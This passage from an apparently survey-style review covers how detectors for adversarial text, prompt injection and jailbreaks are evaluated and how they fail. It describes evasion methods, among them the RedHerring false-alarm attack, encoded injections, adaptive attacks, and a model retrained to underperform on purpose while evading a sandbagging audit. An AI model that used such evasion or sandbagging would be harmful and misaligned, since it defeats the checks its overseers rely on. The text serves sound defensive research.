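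Zhu and colleagues report that RTD-Guard, the newest of these text detectors, has AUROCs between 0.965 and 0.989 against attackers unaware of it, across all 12 combinations of three datasets and four attacks. They took the attacks from the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues but left out SST-2, the dataset on which every detector in that benchmark did worse. Their attacker can query only the classifier. Since ELECTRA, the model RTD-Guard uses, is public, a better-informed attacker could run each candidate synonym through it and keep those it doesn't flag as replacements.

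### Nine attacks, three datasets and two language models

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) presents STAKEOUT, a benchmark that shows how much detection scores vary even when no attacker adapts to the detector. It covers nine attacks on three datasets, with classifiers built on BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. STAKEOUT scores each attack separately, whereas *MEAD* credited a detector only if it caught every successful adversarial version of an image.

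The same paper introduced LAROUSSE, a detector that measures how central the signals a text produces inside the model are among those of training texts with the same label. It repeatedly cuts the cloud of training texts in two at random and averages the share that falls on the same side as the new text. A text at the edge of the cloud often falls on the side with few others.

Colombo and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of attacks and then measured the false positive rate. LAROUSSE with BERT averaged 32%, despite an average AUROC of 0.92. On SST-2, the rate ranged from under 10% for TF-adjusted to over 70% for a misspelling attack by Danish Pruthi and colleagues. Catching 90% of the misspelling attacks would therefore mean rejecting most legitimate reviews.

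The low figure may be less reliable than the high one. Yoo and colleagues had left TF-adjusted out of their own SST-2 tests because it produced only about 80 successful attacks from 1,700 reviews. If the attack did no better in STAKEOUT, the low figure is based on few texts.

Detection also depended on which language model the classifier used. An attack by Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues was hard to detect when the classifier used BERT, but with RoBERTa, LAROUSSE detected it with an AUROC above 0.96. Attacks that fooled the classifier most often, such as TextFooler, tended to be among the easier to detect, and Shen and colleagues noticed the same with their saliency detector. A tester who uses only the strongest attack on the classifier may therefore give the detector an easy test.

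Even the random choice of clean texts could change the outcome. Colombo and colleagues repeated each test with ten different selections. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the false positive rate for two of the attacks varied by more than 30 points between selections. A paper that reports results from only one selection could easily rank two detectors in the wrong order.

AUROC hides much of this variation. When Colombo and colleagues moved a rival detector, which uses Mahalanobis distance, from one layer of BERT to the next, its average AUROC rose only from 88.8% to 90.1%, while its average false positive rate fell from 50% to 32%.

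They also argue that LAROUSSE is protected against gradient attacks because its score has no usable gradient. This protection is weak because many text attacks don't need gradients, and Bryniarski and colleagues had got around a similar obstacle in the steganalysis detector with a smooth approximation. STAKEOUT includes no attack designed to evade LAROUSSE.

### Harmless edits that set off the alarm

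All the attackers so far wanted the classifier to give a wrong label. In *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025), the attacker wants the detector to raise an alarm while the classifier stays right. If moderators keep checking flagged posts and finding nothing wrong, they may stop trusting the detector, and the operator may switch it off, which would let ordinary attacks through.

The attack first finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, as TextFooler does. It then inserts a new word next to one of these, chosen from BERT's suggestions for that position. It looks for a suggestion that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If there is none, it keeps the one that raises the suspicion score most and moves on to the next position. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" made WDR report an attack with 80% confidence, while the classifier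 still labeled the review correctly with 93% confidence.

Rusert tested three detectors on four datasets, with three classifiers for each dataset. The third detector, UAPAD, adds a fixed disturbance to the input and checks whether the label changes. Detection accuracy here means the share of texts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, first for the original texts and then for the edited ones. The table shows how many percentage points it fell, averaged over the classifiers:

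| Detector | AG's News | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 26.4 | 20.3 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 38.7 |
| FGWS | 48.4 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| UAPAD | 45.3 | 20.5 | 48.9 | 41.3 | 39.0 |

In the worst case, the attack raised the share of IMDB reviews that FGWS flagged from 13.5% to 90.9%. The classifiers became three to eight percentage points more accurate on average, because the attack rejected edits that caused errors and kept some that happened to correct them. Some of the detectors performed poorly even before the attack. With one classifier, WDR flagged 45% of unmodified Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

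The usual tests miss this failure because they measure detection only on altered texts that fooled the classifier, and false positives only on unaltered texts. A RedHerring text belongs to neither group, since someone altered it but the classifier still labels it correctly. Both sampling scenarios would discard it as a failed attack. A threshold set for 10% false positives limits false alarms on ordinary texts but does not guarantee a limit on texts written to cause them, whether the detector guards a review site or filters prompts for a language model. Chen and colleagues had raised a related objection to how robustness is measured for images.

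Whether these alarms are false depends on what the detector is for. Rusert counts them as errors because the attack did not fool the classifier. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attacks to their test, they counted such flags as successes because someone had tampered with the text. A company that wants to exclude manipulated reviews from its statistics might want the alarm, but a moderator who only needs correct labels would find it a waste of time.

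Rusert also showed three people 120 texts, along with the classifier's and detector's outputs, and asked whether someone had altered each text to trick the classifier. Their majority answer matched the detector's on 87% of untouched texts, 67% of PWWS attacks and 41% of RedHerring texts. This supports the idea that people would disagree with the alarms, but Rusert did not test whether moderators who see many such alarms would give up on the detector.

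Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped little. With RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy on new RedHerring texts rose from 11% to 16%. Ignoring the detector whenever the classifier's confidence is above 0.9 was simpler and worked better. For FGWS on AG's News, this raised the share of RedHerring texts left unflagged from 35% to 83%, but lowered the detection rate for PWWS from 97% to 89%.

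PWWS usually leaves the classifier with low confidence, but the longer attacks of Yin and colleagues do not. The remedy would cancel the alarm for any text from these longer attacks that the classifier labeled with confidence above 0.9, however strongly the detector flagged it. Rusert did not test the remedy against such attacks.

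## Prompt-injection filters and other detectors for language models

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An application might ask a model to summarise a web page that contains a line telling the model to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. If the model obeys that line, whoever wrote the page has taken control of the application through what is called prompt injection. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, calls the injection direct when the attacker types the instructions as a user, and indirect when they arrive in outside material such as a document or web page.

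Many applications run a filter on text before the model reads it. The filter is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a text contains an injection. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports about 15 milliseconds per prompt for several such filters, and almost eight seconds for GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, on the same task.

An attacker can write any text, so testers have no perturbation budget to hold constant. A filter's score depends mostly on which attacks and harmless texts the tester collects and how closely they resemble the filter's training data.

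### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A programmer might ask a chatbot whether to ignore a warning. When Li and Liu gave a question like this to a filter from the security company ProtectAI, the filter flagged it as an injection. It had given far more weight to the word "ignore", which is common in attacks, than to the rest of the sentence.

To measure how often this happens, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing such words. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no real link to attacks, which left 113. The language model then wrote sentences containing one, two or three of these words. Li and Liu checked by hand that the sentences were harmless.

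They also ran the filters on attacks and on other harmless prompts from existing benchmarks. The table gives the share of each group that was flagged:

| Filter | Attacks | NotInject prompts | Other harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 97% | 99% | 73% |
| Fmops | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Deepset | 92% | 95% | 66% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Lakera Guard | 53% | 12% | 9% |
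| GPT-4o | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| InjecGuard | 77% | 13% | 14% |

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the study, says accuracy on NotInject drops "close to random guessing levels (60%)". That figure fits only ProtectAI's filter, which correctly left 57% of the prompts unflagged. The first three filters in the table left at most 6% unflagged.

NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything would score 100% on it, and a score of 50% does not represent chance. A filter is at chance if it flags NotInject's harmless prompts as often as it flags attacks. By that measure, PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset were at chance or slightly below it, and ProtectAI's filter was five points above.

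This comparison is harsh, because real users don't write only prompts like those in NotInject. All four filters did better than chance on the other harmless prompts. NotInject shows what a filter responds to, but not how often it will raise false alarms in use, unless someone sends such prompts on purpose, as in the RedHerring attack on text detectors.

Li and Liu trained their own filter, InjecGuard, to avoid the problem. They fed a first version every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those fragments, added the prompts to the training data, and retrained the filter from scratch. The retrained filter flagged 13% of NotInject prompts, down from 36%, and caught slightly more attacks. But the added prompts came from the same language model and writing instructions as NotInject,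 so the improvement may be smaller on suspicious-looking prompts from another source.

The threshold matters here too. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, mixed the NotInject prompts with 339 attacks and measured how many attacks each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate. ProtectAI's filter caught one (0.3%). Flagging 5% of prompts at random would have caught about 17.

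On a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts, whose harmless half was not chosen to look suspicious, the same filter caught 33% of attacks at the same false positive rate. None of the detectors Akinrele and Gowda trained did better. A simple model that counts words and word pairs showed the opposite pattern, catching 54% of attacks on the NotInject mixture and 15% on the larger benchmark. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that no detector is best everywhere, but say this does not make existing filters ineffective.

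### Testing on datasets the filter has never seen

Researchers often pool several datasets and split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead held out whole datasets for testing.

Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering injections, jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and harmless text. The detector was a simple classifier trained on the internal signals that a language model produces as it reads a prompt. For the stricter test, Fomin trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. These are the AUROCs with four different language models supplying the signals:

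| Language model | Random split | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the probability that a random attack scores lower than a random harmless prompt rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this increase may come from pooling the outputs of separately trained classifiers in the last column, since their scales may not match. But accuracy on individual datasets fell as well. On one dataset with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the training data excluded prompts from that dataset. On another, accuracy fell by only about one point.

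Fomin's explanation is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only harmless text, such as e-mails from the energy company Enron. A classifier that has seen some of these e-mails in training can label the rest as harmless from their style alone. In a separate test, a classifier using the same internal signals identified the right dataset for 89% of prompts.

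This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Deleting 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources also failed to close the gap.

Two published filters failed in opposite ways on this collection. ProtectAI's filter flagged 4% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's filter caught almost every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

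Akhi withheld types of attack from training instead of datasets. The prompts were synthetic, and most consisted of a task, a short document and an added instruction. Harmless and malicious instructions appeared both inside the document and after it, so a filter could not rely on position. With a random split, Akhi's filter was 100% accurate, but 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack, accuracy fell to 75.5%, on a test set where flagging every prompt would have scored 66%.

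The filter still caught every attack of the types it was trained on. Among unfamiliar types, it caught 88% of attacks that split an instruction into parts, but only 18% of attacks that encode the instruction so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. Image detectors trained on one attack had similarly missed others.

Adding 24 examples of these two types to the training data raised accuracy from 67% to 96.5% on a test set of the remaining attacks of those types and all the harmless prompts. Training on more data of the old kind, or using a larger model, made no consistent difference.

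Training on the 24 examples also caused false alarms. Akhi wrote new encoded prompts, half of them harmless, using encodings that were not in the dataset. The retrained filter caught 96% of the malicious ones, up from 23%, but the share of harmless ones it flagged rose from 8% to 91%. All the encoded text in its training data was malicious, so the filter learned to treat encoding as a sign of attack. ProtectAI's filter flagged 88% of the same harmless prompts.

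Tehabsim and colleagues found a related trade-off in a jailbreak detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples. When the detector guarded Llama-3, replacing 200 of the examples raised detection of one jailbreak family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same replacement lowered the average for the other eleven from 47% to 10% without improving detection of the target family.

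Testers can also write new prompts, which cannot have been in anyone's training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters for harmful requests on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but by only 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2.

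Young suspects that some developers had trained their filters on the public prompts. That may be right, but the two sets also differed in content. All but ten of the new prompts were harmful, and many were disguised as business or research requests, while the public set included several hundred harmless prompts. A filter that rarely flags anything would have been less accurate on the new set even if it had not been trained on the public one.

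### How many flags are correct

About half the prompts in many test sets are attacks, but on a real service attacks may be rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is malicious, and that a filter detects 91% of malicious inputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are malicious and the filter flags 910 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless inputs. The share of flags that are correct is

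910 / (910 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, 95% of the same filter's flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct on the real service, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% while the filter still caught the same share of attacks.

Even a 5% false-positive rate may be optimistic. One jailbreak detector had false-positive rates of 12% to 27% on real users' prompts. At those rates, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct, even if the detector still caught 91% of attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 1% false positives on such prompts, none of the detectors that read a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average. At 42% detection, about 4% of flags would be correct, and more than half of the attacks would get through.

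Operators who use a general-purpose model as the filter have less control, because the model outputs a verdict instead of a score. Fomin tried four differently worded instructions with Llama-3.1-8B. With one wording, the model caught 11% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives, and with another it caught 93% with 18.9%. With the second wording, it also flagged 91% of the harmless e-mails in one dataset.

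A flag is informative even when most flags are wrong. In the worked example, a flagged input is about 18 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. Blocking every flagged input would reject one in 20 legitimate requests, but the operator could send flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check instead.

### Filters as one layer among several

Suppose that the second check is another filter with the same error rates, and that the two make their mistakes independently. The result depends on how the operator combines them:

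| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs blocked | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 91% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Block if both flag | 83% | 0.25% | 25% |
| Block if either flags | 99% | 9.75% | 1.0% |

Real filters often make the same mistakes. PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset each wrongly flagged at least 94% of the NotInject prompts, and at least 88% of the prompts were flagged by all three. Requiring all three to agree before flagging a prompt would therefore remove few of these false alarms.

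Filters that measure different things can complement each other. With Llama-2 as the guarded model and a threshold set for 1% false positives, four detectors that read internal signals caught none of the jailbreaks that end in a specially constructed string. A much simpler detector, which measures how improbable the text is, caught all of them, though it caught only 17% on average across the twelve jailbreak families. Running it alongside one of the others would catch more of the known attacks than using either alone.

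All of these figures come from attacks that nobody adapted to the filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adapted attacks to get past twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) retrained a model against a text audit for deliberate underperformance on tests, and the audit's AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.560.

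Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so their results do not measure how often an attacker would get past a filter combined with other safeguards. They do show that low failure rates on fixed attacks are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. Multiplying two such rates would greatly underestimate the risk of a combined system. In 2017, an adaptive attack had already beaten three image detectors at once.

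The result on deliberate underperformance is also limited, because it comes from small open models and Soopal and colleagues adapted the model only to the text audit. A classifier trained on the model's internal signals still separated the retrained model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. But it also flagged 99% of the examples from models retrained for harmless purposes, so it was detecting the retraining rather than the underperformance.

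Some safeguards work without recognising an attack. If an application needs the user's approval to send an e-mail, an injection that gets past the filter cannot send one on its own. A filter that stops only recycled attacks is still useful in such a system, because fewer injections reach the model and the user has fewer suspicious requests to refuse.
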